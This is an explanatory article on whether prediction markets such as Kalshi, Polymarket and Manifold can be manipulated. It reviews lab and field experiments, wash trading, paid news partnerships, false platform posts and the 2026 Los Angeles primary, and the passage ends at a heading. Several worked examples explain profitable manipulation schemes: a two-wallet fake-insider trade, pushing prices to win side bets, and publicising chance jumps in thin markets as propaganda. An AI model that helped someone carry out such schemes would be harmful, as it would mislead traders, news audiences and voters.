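Suppose a project will either gain a company $60 million or lose it $40 million, with equal probability, so it is worth $10 million on average. There is a 50% chance that a certain speculator knows which outcome will occur. The manager doesn't know, and watches the market for clues. Suppose the speculator doesn't know either, but sells the company's shares short, then sells more. The manager sees the heavy selling and infers a one in three chance that the seller knows the project is bad, and a two in three chance that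 the seller doesn't know the outcome. On those odds, the project is worth (−40 + 2 × 10) / 3, or about −$6.7 million, so the manager cancels it. The company loses a project that was worth having on average, its shares fall, and the speculator buys them back at a profit.

The manager has made no mistake in this example. Sellers often know something, so the manager pays attention to the price, and the speculator can exploit that. If the chance that the speculator was informed were below one in three, the manager would ignore the selling and the scheme would fail.

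In Goldstein and Guembel's model, a speculator without information can profit from manipulating the share price only by selling. Buying could persuade the manager to invest in a bad project, which would reduce the value of the speculator's own shares. Prediction markets lack this protection because their contracts pay on whether an event happens, regardless of whether the decision was good. If a contract pays on whether the company will approve the project, a speculator could profit from buying either "yes" or "no", as long as the manager follows the price.

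An election could work similarly. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of winning, and supporters buy "yes" shares until the price reaches 40 cents, paying about 35 cents a share on average. If nobody outside the market reacts, they have overpaid by 5 cents a share, and informed traders can profit by selling to them. But if donors see the price, decide to back the candidate and raise the real chance to 36%, the shares are worth a cent more than the supporters paid. Informed traders would now lose money by selling below 36 cents, so 6 points of the 10-point push are no longer an error. For the supporters to break even, the real chance has to rise by about half as much as they raised the price.

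A candidate's supporters might still accept a loss to move the price. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), who studied trading on the 2012 US presidential election, point out that manipulating a small election market costs little compared with what a national campaign spends. It is much less certain whether donors or voters respond to the price strongly enough to change an election result, and Smart and colleagues treat the question as open.

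Goldstein and Guembel find, however, that the stock market never reduces the company's expected value overall, because a manager who lost money on average by following the price would stop following it. Donors may take longer to learn to stop following misleading odds, because each of them sees only a few races, and a donor whose candidate loses can't easily tell whether the odds were false or the candidate was unlucky.

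## How quickly do markets undo a push on the price?

Economists have tested how long a push on the price lasts by paying people to distort laboratory markets and by placing their own bets in real ones. The effect vanished within about 20 minutes at a racetrack but was still visible after 60 days on Manifold. Kalshi says one of its own markets recovered in nine seconds.

### In the laboratory

In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published the best-known experiment with a reassuring result. Their participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders learned one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the rest learned the second, so together they had enough information to know exactly what it was worth. In some sessions, several traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*,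 Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) explain that this did little harm because the other traders knew which way the bonus would push the price and allowed for it.

Oprea and other colleagues then added observers, who watched the trading and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a target value, which was unrelated to the asset's true value. The manipulators tried to move the price, but this did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

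Porter took part in both of these experiments, and later worked with Cary Deck and Shengle Lin on one that they deliberately tilted in the manipulator's favour. Eight traders bet on whether an event was "black" or "white". A share paid 100 if it was black and nothing if it was white. Each trader received a private hint that had a two-thirds chance of being right. If *n* of the eight hints point to black, a market that combines them perfectly should reach a price of

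*100 × 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 2⁸⁻ⁿ)*

which is 80 for five hints and 94 for six. A separate group of forecasters received no hints. They watched the trading and divided 100 units of money between the two colours.

Suppose the event is white and only two hints point to black, so the price should be about 6. A forecaster who believes that price does best by putting 5 units on black, and earns 72.5. A forecaster misled into thinking black has an 80% chance puts 85 units on it, and earns 15. The manipulators knew the true colour, and their pay depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong one.

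Under these rules, manipulation did a lot of damage. Deck and colleagues report that well-funded manipulators could destroy the market's ability to combine the traders' information, and that they misled the forecasters. Their design differed from the 2006 experiment in several ways at once:

| | Hanson, Oprea and Porter | Deck, Lin and Porter |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulators' pay | Trading profits plus a bonus for a high median price | Only a reward for the forecasters' mistakes |
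| Cost of a bad trade | Manipulators bore it | Manipulators lost nothing |
| Direction of the push | Always up | Away from the truth, so either up or down |
| Active manipulators | Several | One at most |

Whether traders know the direction of the push probably matters a great deal. They can subtract a push they expect, as Hanson and Oprea's theory says, but not one that might go either way. The number of manipulators matters too, because when several people share the benefit of a distorted price, each would rather leave the losing trades to the others. The two experiments differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show which difference damaged the price.

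Deck and colleagues also ran only one session of each version, so each result depends on one small group of traders. The experiment shows that manipulation can work, but it gives little evidence of how often it does. The closest real equivalent to their manipulators is a government or campaign that treats trading losses as an advertising cost, although it would rarely know the outcome in advance.

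The manipulators mostly distorted completed trades, while the standing bids and offers remained informative. Someone who read the whole order book could therefore have made better forecasts than someone who saw only the latest price.

Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz tested a simpler manipulator in 2010, a program that bought early and sold late whatever the price. It raised the average price when the asset's value was low and some of the human traders knew that value exactly. In other conditions it had little effect, and even when it raised the average price, the final price hardly changed. But the program made money while informed and uninformed traders both lost, which counts against the theory that well-informed traders profit at a manipulator's expense.

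A market can also become less useful when people merely suspect manipulation. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, asked participants acting as managers to make decisions using a market price. The managers made too little use of the price when the market contained manipulators. They also chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation but nobody was manipulating.

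### Horses and presidents

Colin Camerer's 1998 racetrack experiment is a common reason for thinking that real markets are hard to manipulate. At a racetrack, bets go into a pool that the winners share, so a horse's odds depend on how much of the pool is on it. Camerer bet on randomly chosen horses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later. Rasooly and Rozzi report that the effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

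The cancellation explains much of this. Withdrawing a bet takes its money out of the pool, which reverses the push even if no other bettor reacts. If many other bettors had copied the bets, the odds would have stayed distorted after Camerer withdrew the money, so we learn from the experiment that few did. We learn much less about whether bettors would have corrected the odds if he had left the money in.

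Americans bet heavily on elections in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Betting on the 1916 election reached nearly $300 million in 2025 dollars, according to *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality*, which draws on work by the economic historians Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf. Politicians sometimes bet on themselves, hoping to look stronger. Rhode and Strumpf concluded that almost every such attempt moved prices at first, but that prices soon returned close to their previous levels.

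It is hard to tell from historical prices how quickly a market undoes an attack, because nobody knows what the prices would have been without it. If a candidate's price rises from 40 cents to 45 and returns to 41, the attack may have had no lasting effect, or bad news may have lowered the price and hidden a lasting effect. Historians are also more likely to hear about a clumsy attack, which produces an obvious spike, than about slow buying that other traders mistook for real support.

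A study of the 1999 state election in Berlin avoids part of this problem because it quotes an email that set out the plan to move the price. Deck and colleagues describe that attempt as successful but short-lived.

Rhode and Strumpf also placed their own bets on the Iowa markets during the 2000 presidential election, and the effects faded quickly. They made only 15 bets, though, in two closely related markets. That is enough to detect a large distortion that lasts for weeks, but ordinary price changes could easily hide a small one.

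The Iowa market also limited each person's investment to $500, which made it difficult for anyone to have much influence on the price. Smart and colleagues point out that newer platforms let some traders hold positions worth millions of dollars, so the older evidence may not apply to those platforms. But the limits also held back traders who might have corrected a push, so removing them helps both the traders who push the price and those who correct it.

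On the morning of October 23, 2012, someone placed a large order for Mitt Romney contracts on Intrade, then a leading election market. The price jumped from just under 41 cents to nearly 49, suggesting an almost tied race, and then quickly fell back, according to *When Predictions Become News*. The media barely noticed, and nobody has confirmed who placed the order.

Rothschild and Sethi found a more persistent buyer in Intrade's records for the last two weeks of that campaign. One trader accounted for about a third of the money bet on Romney and lost nearly $4 million. Romney's price was often higher on Intrade than on Betfair, a British exchange, which suggests that steady buying can hold a price up much longer than a single order can. The trader may have wanted to make Romney look competitive, but may also have been hedging or wrong about his chances.

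The French trader's $45 million bet on Trump in 2024 is an even less certain example of manipulation. An opinion article in CoinDesk (2024) argued before the election that other traders would have corrected the price if this buyer had been wrong. Anyone who thought Kamala Harris had a 55% chance could buy her shares for 40 cents, for an expected return of almost 38%. Once the buyer's existence became public, the price should have come down.

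That argument assumes that enough people were willing to risk tens of millions of dollars on the other side, but it does show why a high price that survives publicity isn't proof of manipulation. Trump won, and the trader later told the Wall Street Journal that he had commissioned polls asking people how their neighbours would vote. If he had better information than the market, his bets made the price more accurate, and other traders had nothing to undo.

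### Random pushes in 817 markets

To measure how long a push lasts, researchers need to compare the pushed markets with similar ones that nobody pushed. Rasooly and Rozzi made this comparison on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024, assigning 817 markets at random to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought "no" until it fell by 5, and they left the third alone. They recorded the prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

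The pushes opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the "yes" and "no" groups. Because the groups were otherwise alike, any gap that remained was very likely due to the pushes. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, based on the paper's standard errors.

| Time since the push | Remaining gap | Range | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
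| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

By the 60th day, 46 of the markets had resolved, so their prices no longer depended on what traders thought. Among the remaining markets, the gap was 5.9 points.

Upward pushes seemed to last a little better than downward ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. After a week, average prices in the "yes" group were 4.4 points above those in the untouched markets, while prices in the "no" group were 3.1 points below.

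The correction also slowed. If the gap had kept shrinking at the pace of the first week, it would have been about 3 points after 30 days and less than 1 point after 60. Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts some slowing, because traders have less to gain from correcting a price as it gets closer to its old level. Another likely reason is that the average includes some markets where people traded every day and others where almost nobody did. On Manifold, a price stays where the last trade left it until someone trades again.

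Manifold's prices are fairly accurate in spite of this. Events priced at around 40% have happened about 40% of the time. A platform can have a good record and still have prices that are easy to push, because the record mostly reflects markets that nobody was trying to manipulate.

These markets were very small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the push and only 10 in some. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money (worth $2). Trading in the average market had totalled about $19 at that exchange rate, compared with $5,817 over the life of the median Polymarket contract. News organisations are unlikely to quote a market this small, and professional traders have no reason to watch it.

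The experiment also left out markets due to close within 30 days. That excludes most bets on sport, the weather and the next few minutes of bitcoin trading, where new information arrives quickly and may soon outweigh the effect of a push.

The use of play money is a weaker objection. Users couldn't cash out their winnings, but they could donate them to charity, and they cared how much those donations were worth. In April 2024, Manifold announced that it would cut the donation value of its currency by 90%. In the following week, before the cut took effect, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold. However, the cut may have slowed the experiment's later corrections, because some markets were still in their 60-day window when it took effect.

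Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger. They made only one trade in each market, while a real manipulator could buy again whenever the price slipped, or leave comments to support the new price. A manipulator could also vary the size of the push, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect a moderate push lasts best, because a tiny one achieves little and a huge one looks suspicious.

### Which markets resisted best

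Some markets recovered faster than others. The table compares the gap that remained after a week between markets with more of a given characteristic and those with less. Most rows split the markets at the median.

| Characteristic | Gap where higher | Gap where lower | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.04 |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
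| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.07 |
| Total trading since the market opened | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.19 |

Recent trading made the clearest difference. Most of the markets had no trades in the day before the push, so this row compares markets with some trades in that period to markets with none. A forecast on Metaculus probably helped because it gave traders another estimate to compare with the price. Only about 9% of the markets had one, so that result is uncertain.

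The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the characteristic had no effect. Only the p-value for recent trading is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with five comparisons there is a fair chance of getting one such result by luck. But all five differences are in the direction the model predicts. Busy markets may still recover quickly for other reasons. They may be about subjects with more news, for example, in which case adding traders to a market on an obscure subject wouldn't help as much.

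Prices were still distorted after a week even in the quarter of sampled markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 each. The gap there was 6.3 points.

### The test with redeemable money

In September 2024, Manifold introduced markets in a currency called Sweepcash, which users could redeem for dollars at about one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated their experiment on 110 of these markets. This time they pushed prices by 4 points, because their first paper was already circulating and they worried that traders would become suspicious of a series of bets that each moved a price by exactly 5. The average push cost $15.72, and the most expensive cost $175.

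The initial gap of 8 points shrank to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six. Traders had therefore undone 42% of the push by then, compared with 25% after seven days in the play-money markets. These estimates come from only 110 markets, so the true gap after six days could have been anywhere from 1.8 to 7.5 points.

Real money may not be the reason for the faster recovery, because the Sweepcash markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders had undone 43% of the push in the Sweepcash markets and 51% in the play-money ones. Rasooly and Rozzi planned to follow the Sweepcash prices for only a week because the sample was small. Manifold closed its Sweepcash markets in February 2025, before 21 of the 110 had reached the seventh day.

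Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a market with millions of dollars in it would recover more slowly than a smaller one from a push of a given size. In a very large market, traders must risk far more money to bring the price back, and they may also think that anyone who spends so much must know something. But large markets also attract many more traders with the money and skill to respond. A randomized experiment on a market that size would show which effect is stronger, but it would be expensive, and few such markets exist.

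### Kalshi's nine seconds

Michigan Public reports that Kalshi studied one of these larger markets, related to the 2026 mayoral primary in Los Angeles. One trader bet more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, a Republican former reality television star, and Kalshi says the bet moved the odds for only nine seconds.

Such a quick recovery is plausible in an order book, because other traders who see no reason for the jump can post new offers at the old price within seconds, and many use programs to do so. Unlike with an automated market maker, they don't first have to spend as much as the manipulator did.

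But Kalshi chose the example and has a strong interest in the result. It cited the study when answering concerns that fake polls and other misinformation could move its election markets. A company with thousands of markets can easily find one that recovered quickly, and it has little reason to publicize those that didn't.

Michigan Public's account also leaves out how far the price moved and whether the trader placed one order or many. If the trader spent the money over several weeks, a nine-second jump after one order is weak evidence of the effect of all that buying. The "more than a million dollars" may not refer to cash. If the figure counts each contract as a dollar, as Kalshi does when it reports volume, a million contracts at 10 cents each would have cost only $100,000.

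A single market can't show whether a push had a small lasting effect. Suppose a purchase raised the price by 6 points and the price fell back by 5 within nine seconds. The remaining point could be ordinary movement, so nobody could tell whether the purchase had caused it. Rasooly and Rozzi could measure effects of a few points only because they averaged over hundreds of markets and had a comparison group.

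A price can also return to its old level after a push and still be wrong. Kalshi reported on its news site that Pratt's chance of reaching the second round had fallen from 82% to 23% as the vote count continued in early June. He didn't reach it. An 82% favourite will sometimes lose, so this doesn't prove that the earlier price was wrong. But if it was too high, a market that quickly returned to it after a push was still overestimating his chance.

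### When a few seconds are enough

A short-lived push can still pay if another contract depends on the price at that moment. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reports an alleged case from September 2024. A smaller Polymarket market, which closed on September 6, paid out according to the price in the main market on the US presidential election. Users claimed that wealthy traders were pushing the main market's price to win a $4 million pot in the smaller one.

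The users' evidence was a set of screenshots showing large sell orders and sharp price swings. The screenshots don't identify the traders or prove what they wanted. But traders did have an incentive to push the price, because they could win the smaller market without predicting the election or keeping the price up after that market closed.

Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts had the same weakness, because any correction after a last-second push came too late to change who got paid.

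Other traders may also make a push larger. In *Guessing Games*, Sethi describes how someone with two wallets could exploit the belief that insider trading is common. The person would use one wallet to place a bet that looks like an insider's, wait for other traders to copy it, and then use the second wallet to bet the other way at the better price those traders created.

Suppose an attack on some country has a 10% chance, and "yes" trades at 10 cents. The first wallet buys 1,000 "yes" shares for $120, and copycats push the price to 25 cents. The second wallet then buys 10,000 "no" shares at 75 cents. Those shares cost $7,500 and are worth $9,000 on average, a gain of $1,500, while the first wallet loses $20 on average. The trader doesn't need inside information, but does need people to buy 10,000 "yes" shares at 25 cents. Sethi says a suspected insider could easily have done this, but doesn't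 claim to have caught anyone doing it.

An investigator who looked only at the first wallet would see an unlucky gambler. The trader would profit from the price correction.

### Does heavy trading make a price safe?

High trading volume is weak evidence that a price would be hard to push. Volume records past trades, but the cost of moving a price depends on the offers open now and on how quickly traders would replace them, so the order book is a better guide. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, total trading since a market opened was the least reliable predictor of recovery among the five characteristics.

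Some of the volume is also false. In wash trading, linked accounts trade with each other to make a market look busier than it is. Suppose one person owns two wallets and passes 1,000 shares between them 100 times at 50 cents a share. Polymarket would count this as $50,000 of volume, even though nobody else has expressed an opinion and traders have no new money to counter a push on the price.

Columbia University researchers Allen Sirolly, Hongyao Ma, Yash Kanoria and Rajiv Sethi estimated in 2025 that wash trading made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over roughly three years. The share reached almost 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell sharply the following spring, and was back at about 20% by October 2025. Over the whole period, it was about 45% in sports markets and 17% in election markets.

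The researchers couldn't see who owned the wallets, so they looked for groups of wallets that traded mainly with each other and closed their positions soon after opening them. The figures are estimates, because a group of legitimate trading programs might sometimes look similar and a careful wash trader might escape notice. Polymarket charged no fees on most trades at the time, which made wash trading cheap. One likely motive was the hope that Polymarket would later reward active users with its own cryptocurrency.

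Removing a quarter of the volume wouldn't change anyone's view of a market with $100 million in trading. How unevenly wash trading is spread across markets matters more than the average. If a market reports $500,000 in volume, readers can't tell from that figure whether $450,000 of it is genuine or only $50,000. Outsiders couldn't use the same method on Kalshi, which publishes the price, size and time of each trade but not the accounts behind it, but Kalshi does check its customers' identities.

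Genuine volume doesn't guarantee a steady price either. The political scientists Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied the 2024 election markets, which were among the busiest prediction markets up to then, and found signs that prices overreacted and then swung back. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) presents their findings as a warning to news organisations. Overreaction to real news isn't manipulation, and traders did correct some of their mistakes, but anyone who quoted the price before a correction would have passed on an error.

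## What happens when news coverage treats odds as fact?

Since late 2025, a run of news and search companies have begun showing Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices to people who may never have traded a contract. The platforms also post odds on X themselves, and pay other people to share them. These are the main arrangements with news and search companies:

| Company | Platform | Where the odds appear | Known financial tie |
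|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Kalshi | A ticker and a regular segment, "The Odds" | Kalshi reportedly pays CNN |
| CNBC | Kalshi | A ticker, web articles and a page on Kalshi's site | CNBC owns a small stake in Kalshi and earns money for new customers |
| Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal | Polymarket | Panels on its websites, some print pages and a calendar of company results | Terms undisclosed |
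| CBS News | Kalshi | Coverage of the 2026 elections | Kalshi sponsors the use of its data |
| Google Finance | Both | Answers to typed questions | None announced |

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said CNN would not pay for the data, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). The journalist Judd Legum, who investigated the CNN and CNBC deals in July 2026, cites reports in The Wrap and The New Yorker that Kalshi pays CNN. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) suggests why a platform might pay a news outlet. Kalshi and Polymarket are fighting US states over whether they run financial exchanges or gambling businesses. Most of their trading is on sport, so it helps them to be seen as a source of serious information about politics and the economy.

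The displays differ in how much they show. CJR's *Odds and Ends* (2026) reports that in April 2026, CNN's ticker gave a 36% chance that the US would take control of any part of Greenland before January 21, 2029. The ticker included the deadline but not the trading volume or the market's depth. Google Finance lets people type a question about, say, GDP growth and see the current probabilities and how they have changed, according to Dunnette's *Google Finance adds AI features for research, earnings and more* (2025). This price history can reveal a sudden jump, but Google's announcement mentions neither volume nor depth. Polymarket and Dow Jones plan to put some odds in print, where they will be hours old by the time anyone reads them.

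### The odds on Greenland

On January 7, 2026, CNN's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, told viewers that Kalshi's odds of the US buying part of Greenland during Trump's term had tripled in less than a week, from 12% to 36%. He and his co-host, John Berman, then discussed a second contract, on whether Trump would acquire part of Greenland by any means, with odds of 43%. Berman took this to mean that "a lot of people made bets".

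A price of 43% doesn't show how many people bet, and Kalshi doesn't publish that number. Legum found in the trading data that the second contract had risen from 30% to 39% between January 3 and 5 on only $24,000 of "yes" trades. It had briefly reached 60% on January 4. If the $24,000 counts each contract as a dollar, as Kalshi's volume figures do, the buyers paid only about $8,000.

Nobody has shown that anyone manipulated this price. Trump was threatening to take Greenland at the time, so traders had good reason to raise their estimates. A price can also rise on very little trading when sellers withdraw their offers after news. But viewers heard the 43% as evidence of what a crowd believed, without learning that the price had swung between 30% and 60% over one weekend.

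Legum also cites a February 2026 study by a researcher at the National Economics University in Vietnam, who analyzed 292 million trades and found that Kalshi's political prices tend to be too close to 50%, which makes unlikely events look likelier than they are. Legum offers Greenland as an example, though a single contract can't confirm an average bias. Enten also told viewers that Trump had an 8% chance of appearing on a $250 bill. That number is easier to doubt, because US law has barred living people from the currency for 160 years and Congress had not acted on a bill to change that.

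### Who tells the audience about the money?

By early July, CNN had run "The Odds" at least 115 times, by Legum's count. The segments end with a line saying Kalshi "brought" them to viewers, but Kalshi leaves that line out of the clips it posts on X. CNBC had published 58 articles that did little more than report a Kalshi price. Legum found that CNBC wrote about Kalshi at least 22 times without mentioning its financial interest.

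CNBC replied that it discloses commercial relationships when they are "directly relevant to the story". Popular Information's *Kalshi, CNBC, and CNN respond* tests that explanation by comparing similar articles. A May article on whether traders expected Elon Musk to become a trillionaire carried the disclosure, but a June article on whether they expected SpaceX to reach Mars did not. The stake seems equally relevant to both. CBS News was more open, at least in the description of its video *The hottest midterm races on Kalshi* (2026), which names Kalshi as the sponsor.

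CNN and Kalshi both argue that the odds are one source of information among several. Popular Information asks why Kalshi then needs to pay. Any network can quote Kalshi's public prices for free, so paying makes sense for Kalshi only if it brings more coverage than the prices would otherwise get.

Exclusivity may matter more than disclosure for detecting a false price. CNN's agreement with Kalshi stops it from reporting Polymarket's odds. When someone manipulates a price on one platform, the simplest warning sign is a gap between that price and the same contract's price elsewhere, which CNN can't show viewers. CNN can still compare Kalshi's prices with polls from many companies. Fox News, another Kalshi partner, has said it will not rely on Kalshi for election coverage, according to The New Republic's *The Media’s Embrace of Prediction Markets Could Be a Devil’s Bargain*.

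### Betting companies that post the news

Kalshi and Polymarket also publish what look like news alerts. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* lists several false or unverified ones. Polymarket invented a quotation from Jeff Bezos, who denied it publicly. It claimed during a communications blackout, when almost nobody could check, that Iran's government had "lost control" of Tehran. It also announced that Minnesota was about to lose a seat in Congress because of deportations, and the Department of Homeland Security spread that post before Polymarket deleted it.

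The false post most relevant to prices came from Kalshi, which suggested that the US and Denmark were in "technical talks" over a purchase of Greenland. Denmark explained that the talks were about Arctic security, and Kalshi deleted the post. Kalshi had open contracts on Greenland, so the post gave its own customers a false reason to buy "yes". Axios doesn't report whether the price moved. Kalshi's spokeswoman, Elisabeth Diana, said that the company rarely makes such mistakes and that getting a few posts wrong among hundreds is different from making up news for attention.

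Polymarket has continued to post falsehoods. In August 2026, it announced that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, would require customers at city-owned grocery stores to show identification, which he had not said. The post drew 19.6 million views, according to Popular Information's *The “truth machine” is lying to you*, and Polymarket used it to promote a contract on whether Mamdani would open a store by the end of the year. An identification rule has little effect on whether a store opens, so the post looks more like advertising than an attempt to move the price.

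The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found at least eleven X accounts that presented themselves as sources of news or updates and were visibly linked to Polymarket. Most displayed a badge that only Polymarket can grant. Together the accounts drew more than three times as many impressions (times a post appears on a screen) as Polymarket's official account, according to CJR's *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (2026). One account averaged over 200 million impressions a month. Another had covered the war in Ukraine until its owner sold it and it reappeared as "PolymarketIntel".

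One of these accounts claimed that over 70% of licensed US realtors had sold no homes in the previous year, but the figure in the report it cited was 5% of active realtors. Another suggested that Trump was considering abolishing NASA, when he had only proposed deep cuts.

The Tow Center gives examples rather than an error rate, so its findings can't show whether these accounts are less reliable than other popular accounts on X. It couldn't establish which of the accounts Polymarket pays, and it notes that the false claims were not necessarily tied to any bet. Kalshi gave up its badges in February 2026. A spokesperson told the Tow Center that the company wanted to avoid any association with "something that might move a market".

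### Los Angeles, June 2026

The Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2 would send two candidates to a second round in November. Karen Bass, the incumbent, was expected to take one place. Prediction-market traders favoured Spencer Pratt, the Republican television star, for the other, although the largest polls of likely voters had him third, behind Nithya Raman. CNBC reported in a headline that traders said Bass and Pratt "will advance to runoff".

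Pratt was second on election night, and then his lead over Raman shrank. Los Angeles counts many postal ballots late, and these tend to favour Democrats. *Kalshi Asks Influencers to Take Down Sponsored Conspiracy Posts* (Pearl, 2026) reports that on June 6 Pratt had 28.2% of the vote and Raman 24.9%, but Polymarket gave Raman a 95% chance of advancing.

The uncounted ballots explain the apparent contradiction between those numbers. Pearl quotes an analyst's estimate that Raman, who had just won a batch by 21 points, needed to win the remaining ballots by 9 or 10. If she was 3.3 points behind and needed a margin of about 9.5, roughly a quarter of the votes were uncounted. If those votes split as the latest batch had, she would finish about 3 points ahead. Traders could do this arithmetic, so the collapse in Pratt's odds was a sign that the market was working well.

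Some influencers presented it as a sign of fraud. David Freeman, who posts as Gunther Eagleman to 1.7 million followers, shared Kalshi's odds with the question "Is CA cheating to get Spencer Pratt out?" Mila Joy, another Trump supporter, shared a Polymarket graph of Pratt's falling odds and said officials would keep counting until he lost. Both posts carried a small "paid partnership" label. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) cites two people who used to work on the programmes as saying the platforms had offered up to $500 a post.

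The companies probably didn't ask for claims of fraud, but Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council explains how the payments could encourage them. Influencers need attention, so they share odds that please their audience. If those odds turn out to be wrong, an influencer who might lose a lucrative contract by blaming the market can keep it by blaming the election instead.

Kalshi responded on June 5 by asking several influencers to delete their posts, as Semafor first reported, and then banned its paid partners from questioning the integrity of an election. Polymarket reminded its partners of its rules but didn't ask anyone to delete a post. The "paid partnership" labels disappeared from posts by two of its influencers, while Joy's post stayed up with its label. Removing the label from an old post may end the company's association with it, but it also hides from later readers that somebody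 was paid to write it.

In a letter published by Senator Padilla's office (2026) on August 26, Senators Alex Padilla and Mark Warner wrote that some of the same accounts were still posting election misinformation as paid partners after the primary. In July, several influencers shared charts of the falling odds that Congress would pass the SAVE Act, a voting bill backed by Trump, and some added calls to pass it. X's rules forbid political content in paid partnerships. The senators also asked whether influencers may bet on the markets they are paid to promote, since they could buy before a post and sell after it. The letter gives no example of anyone doing so.

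For years, late vote counting has fed claims that California's elections are crooked, and Trump himself called the Los Angeles race rigged. Prediction markets didn't create that belief, but their odds added a graph that appeared to show a victory being taken away. Stephen Richer, a former Republican election official in Arizona, compared it to 2020 graphs in which Joe Biden's vote total suddenly jumped as officials counted more ballots. Michigan Public reports that only some of the fraud claims relied on odds, and nobody has measured how many people those claims persuaded.

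None of this required a manipulated price. But if someone had pushed up Pratt's odds before the vote, the later fall would have been larger and the graph more convincing. The trade would have lost money but been useful to anyone who wanted to discredit the result.

### Forged odds, and real odds with the wrong label

People can also invent the odds. In January 2026, a screenshot circulated that showed a prediction market about the investment strategist Tom Lee, but no such market existed. People rarely check such a picture against the platform's own site, partly because paid partners and affiliates have made screenshots of odds so common on X that a fake one doesn't look out of place.

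A real price can mislead just as badly if readers mistake which outcome it refers to. On June 1, the day before the Los Angeles primary, Polymarket posted that Bass had surged to 64% and reminded readers that the next day was Election Day. The 64% was her chance of winning the whole contest, which would continue to November unless someone took more than half the primary vote. A reader who looked up the price would have found that it was genuine, and might not have checked which outcome it was for.

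Vincent writes in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* that Google added to the confusion in April 2026, when Google News briefly listed Polymarket's betting pages among news stories before removing them.

### Could a government use the odds as propaganda?

In the Atlantic Council's scenario, a foreign government moves a thin market with a six-figure trade and then publicizes the new price. In a second version, an intelligence service hacks the email of a company or government agency, bets on what it learns, and publicizes the price rise as a sign of what is coming. The service profits from the secret and spreads alarm without having to publish the stolen documents. The Atlantic Council adds that AI-generated video or text could serve as fabricated evidence in either version.

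The Atlantic Council cites no documented case of such an operation. The closest incident it cites is the indictment of at least two people in Israel for betting on classified information, which is informed trading and had no reported propaganda purpose.

Parts of the scenario have happened separately. In the Greenland contract, a few thousand dollars of trading accompanied a large move in odds that CNN then discussed on air. In the Los Angeles posts, influencers turned a price movement into a political story within a day, although they had not moved the prices themselves.

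That suggests an easier method than the Atlantic Council's. Kalshi and Polymarket list thousands of contracts. If 2,000 thin markets each have a 1% chance on a given day of jumping ten points for no good reason, about 20 will. A propagandist can wait for a convenient jump and publicize it, at no cost and without making a trade that investigators could find. The propagandist needs to pay to move a price only when a particular market has to move on a particular day.

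### Do published odds change what voters do?

Jared DeMarinis, who runs elections in Maryland, told AFP that lopsided odds could depress turnout and inspire false claims, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026).

The best-known evidence comes from *Projecting Confidence* (2020), in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes studied statistical forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning. According to Vincent, they found that such forecasts can reduce turnout by making the result seem more certain than it is.

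A small lead in the polls can mean a high chance of winning. Suppose polls put a candidate at 52% in a two-way race, and polls of this kind typically miss by 2 points. The candidate then has about an 84% chance of winning. The race is close, but 84% sounds like a landslide, especially to someone who mistakes it for a share of the vote. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, says people often confuse the two.

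Market odds take the same form, so they could plausibly have the same effect. The effect might be weaker if people trust bettors less than statisticians, or stronger if a ticker repeats the odds all day. It is hard to measure in real elections because the closeness of a race affects both the odds and how many people vote.

Lower turnout also has to be uneven to change a result, and the trailing candidate's supporters may stay at home too if they think the race is over. In a race that would otherwise finish 52 to 48, the leading candidate loses only if nearly 8% of their supporters stay at home while all of the opponent's supporters vote. At 50.5 to 49.5, it would take only about 2%. Accurate odds on a race that close should be nowhere near certain, but a false price could make it look safe, whether somebody manipulated the market or traders misjudged the race. A false price therefore does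 more harm than an accurate but lopsided one.

The effect on donations and candidates' reputations is even harder to judge. *Odds and Ends* quotes Adam Johnson of the Real News Network, who points out that Kalshi gave Mamdani an 8% chance in February 2025 and asks what would have happened if CNN had made that number central to its coverage. Mamdani might have struggled to raise money, or his supporters might have worked harder. His win doesn't answer the question, because CNN was not yet running the segment.

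### The platforms' replies

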